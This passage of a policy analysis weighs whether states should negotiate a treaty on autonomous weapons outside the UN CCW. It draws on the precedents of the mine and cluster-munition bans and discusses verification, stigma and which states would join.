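The campaigners are closer to the truth, although the Swiss have a point. The previous mandate, from 2023, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". States are now drafting a whole instrument, and they have a deadline. A diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* was encouraged that a protocol "remains a possibility". But Russia or the United States can still veto one in 2028, and the CCW has not adopted a new protocol since 2003.

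### A treaty without the drone powers

Supporters could leave the CCW and write their own treaty, as supporters of bans on mines and cluster munitions did. In October 1996, after the CCW had agreed only weak limits on mines, Canada invited governments to return and sign a ban by the end of 1997, and they signed it that December. Norway started a similar process for cluster munitions in February 2007, and states signed that treaty in December 2008.

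Wan and colleagues identify four ways in which Norway's Oslo Process differed from the CCW: states committed to a goal before they started, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting, and included campaign groups. The final conference adopted the text without a vote, but because a vote was possible, no country could block it alone. Wan and colleagues want concerned states to do the same for autonomous weapons now. Rauf expects their decision to depend on whether the CCW produces anything useful by 2028.

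The best argument for a treaty without strong verification is that bans can affect countries that never join. The United States had not joined the ban on cluster munitions, but in 2016 its last manufacturer of them, Textron, said it would stop production, partly because political opposition had made foreign sales hard to approve. Textron's weapon, the CBU-105, scattered 40 small warheads that each searched for a vehicle, so it was an autonomous weapon by most definitions. A drone treaty could put similar pressure on manufacturers, banks and exporters, though probably less on companies in Russia.

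A treaty made by willing states could also include better verification than the CCW's members would ever agree to. Its members could vote to train investigators, make armies keep sealed records of drone attacks, and test both on their own forces. Rivals could then see whether the methods worked before exposing their own weapons.

The first argument against such a treaty is about membership. The law professor Rebecca Crootof, quoted by Scharre and Lamberth, argues that it would be difficult to call a ban successful if the states that make or use the weapon stayed out. A treaty without Russia, the United States and Israel would leave out the countries most likely to use autonomous drones. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has this problem. At the UN, 122 countries voted for it, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined, and none has disarmed because of it.

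Stigma also depends on evidence of violations. Photographs of unexploded bomblets in a village embarrass the army that dropped them. But an army accused of using autonomous drones can say that an operator chose every target, as Turkey did in the Libyan case, and outsiders usually can't prove otherwise. The stigma that helped the bans on mines and cluster munitions would therefore be weaker for drones.

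The states that most need protection would also have the most to lose by joining. The five countries that left the mine treaty did so because they feared Russia, and they would hardly give up autonomous drones while Russia was using them. Most members would probably be countries like Austria and New Zealand, which are unlikely to use the weapons anyway.

A treaty without strong verification would still be worth having, since it would require little of its members and might discourage sales and investment elsewhere. It would not protect anyone from an attack, and governments should not present it as disarmament. It would probably most affect countries that have not yet bought autonomous drones, which is a reason to start before 2028. By then more armies will have trained with the software and be less willing to give it up.
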